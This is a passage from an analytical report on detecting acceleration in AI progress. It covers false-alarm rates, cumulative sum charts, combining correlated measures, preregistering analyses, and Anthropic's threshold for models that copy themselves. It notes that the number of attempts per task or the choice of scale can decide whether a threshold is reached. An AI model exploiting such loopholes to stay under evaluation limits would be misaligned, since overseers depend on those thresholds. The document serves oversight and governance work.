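In practice the delay was longer than in the simulations. METR dates Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025. When Mythos Preview appeared six months later, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether AI progress was accelerating. METR published its estimate in November 2026, 13 months after the date it gives for the start of the faster progress.

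Testing after every release also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, six tests a year will produce at least one false alarm in 26% of years. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, the branch of statistics for data that arrive one piece at a time.

A common tool of that kind is the cumulative sum chart. After each release, the company adds the model's gain to a running total and subtracts the gain expected at a pace halfway between normal and double. The total never drops below zero, and the company raises the alarm when it passes a line chosen in advance to keep false alarms rare. For Anthropic, the amount subtracted for two months would be about 3.5 points. Mythos Preview gained about 9 points on Opus 4.6 in that time, which would have raised the total from zero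 to 5.5. Mythos 5 then gained only 2.4, which would have lowered it to 4.4. With the line at 5, the company would have raised the alarm in April, and the total would have fallen below the line in June. The chart reacts quickly, but one large gain doesn't show whether the faster pace will last.

### Several measures at once

A company can also track several measures and raise the alarm when enough of them show an acceleration. Suppose it tracks four independent measures, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real acceleration.

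| Alarm if | False alarms | Real accelerations caught |
|---|---|---|
| any one measure triggers | 34% | 99.8% |
| at least two trigger | 5% | 97% |
| at least three trigger | 0.4% | 82% |
| all four trigger | 0.01% | 41% |

If four independent measures each have a 10% chance of a false alarm, raising the alarm when any one of them triggers gives a 34% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.9⁴). Requiring all four to trigger nearly eliminates false alarms but misses most real accelerations. Requiring at least two gives fewer false alarms than using one measure alone and catches more real accelerations.

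Real measures are not independent. Suppose that 5% of the time some shared flaw, such as a batch of new benchmarks that happen to suit the latest models, sets off all four at once. Each measure still has a 10% false-alarm rate overall, but all four now give false alarms together 5% of the time, which is 500 times as often as if they were independent. If the measures were independent, four alarms together would be about 4,000 times as likely under a real acceleration as without one. With the shared flaw, they are only about 8 times as likely, which makes them hardly more convincing than a single alarm.

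The measures share some models and benchmarks. Epoch AI also notes that the three measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields are natural targets for training because computers can check the answers automatically.

Related measures can still differ on how large an acceleration was and when it began. According to Epoch AI, progress sped up in 2024 by 90% on its own index, starting in April, and by 40% on METR's time horizons, starting in October. An alarm set at 1.5 times the old rate would have been triggered only by the index. At 1.3 times, either measure would have triggered it, but a rule that required both to cross the threshold would have had to wait for the change in time horizons, which began six months later.

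Measures other than benchmarks would add more information. Todd looks at the combined revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. For example, if one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 1 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays constant.

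Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other measures: how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first is closer to the cause of a feedback loop than a benchmark score is, so it could give earlier warning. Outsiders would have to rely on the company's data, so Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators check it.

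*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining different kinds of evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. For the four measures above, the network would include the shared flaw as a possible cause of all four alarms, so it would not count them as four separate pieces of evidence. The paper demonstrates the method on AI-assisted phishing. However, somebody has to supply the probabilities, and for rare events those may be little more than guesses.

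### Fixing the choices in advance

A company that chooses its scale, baseline and alarm rule after seeing the results can arrive at the answer it prefers, even without meaning to. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic could have picked a slope ratio of 1.86 or 4.3. A company can avoid this by preregistering its analysis, as medical researchers do with drug trials. Before testing a new model, it would publish its choice of benchmarks, scale, models, dates, baseline and curve, along with the probability at which it will act.

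Anthropic's 2023 policy, an early attempt at a preset rule, shows how much such a rule has to specify. It set a limit for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A model would reach the limit by passing at least half of a set of tasks, where passing meant succeeding in at least one attempt in ten. The number of attempts per task can decide whether a model reaches the limit. Suppose a model has exactly a 10% chance of success on every task, and evaluators count a task as passed after a single success. With six attempts per task, the model passes 47% of tasks on average and stays under the limit. With seven, it passes 52%. People also argued later about which tasks the policy meant, because of how it was worded.

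*Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of that policy with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, objected that such a limit is hard to relate to the risk to society. It preferred limits on risk itself, such as a 0.01 percentage-point increase in the chance of a biological catastrophe. A limit on risk would be more meaningful, but no test can measure so small a probability directly, so a company would have to estimate it through a long chain of assumptions. By choosing those assumptions, the company would regain much of the freedom that the fixed limit was supposed to remove.

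### The case for judgment and the replies to it

Developers have practical reasons to keep some freedom in how they set and measure thresholds. Once a test saturates, a threshold score on it no longer separates a dangerous model from one that is merely better. New kinds of training can also make an old measure misleading, as Kaplan argues about pretraining loss. In March 2025, Anthropic committed in general terms to re-evaluating its thresholds. METR's experience inside the company also supports some flexibility, because researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence, and nobody could have written a rule a year earlier that covered all of it.

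Critics mostly accept that judgment is necessary but want it to be easier to check. METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate. It recommended larger surveys with better wording and finer answer options, and asked the company to report evidence that would reveal a change earlier. Mowshowitz complains that the August report concedes several objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative even when the evidence is uncertain, because otherwise nobody can tell when a model is getting close to one.

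A vague rule can also include an unstated strong preference for not raising the alarm. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic treated its research threshold as not reached if most of the surveyed staff thought the model could not do a junior researcher's job and most put their own speed-up below threefold. But if a quarter of the people who use a model every day think it could do that job, there is a substantial chance that they are right. Under a majority rule, their answers would not change the result, which makes sense only if a false alarm is at least as bad as failing to notice that the threshold has been reached.

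Secrecy makes the problem worse. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern, especially for a company worried about the pace of AI. But outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell careful judgment from a convenient conclusion. A rule published in advance is one of the few things they can check.

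A company could combine a preset rule with its own judgment by letting judgment add alarms but not cancel them. The rule would automatically start an outside review, and the company could start one earlier if other evidence worried it. This would produce more false alarms than the rule alone. If the rule and the company's judgment each raise a false alarm 10% of the time, independently of each other, the combined rate is 19%. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a review, but probably too high if it stops development. When a test saturates, the company would run both the old test and its replacement on several models before retiring the old one, so that the trend stays comparable.
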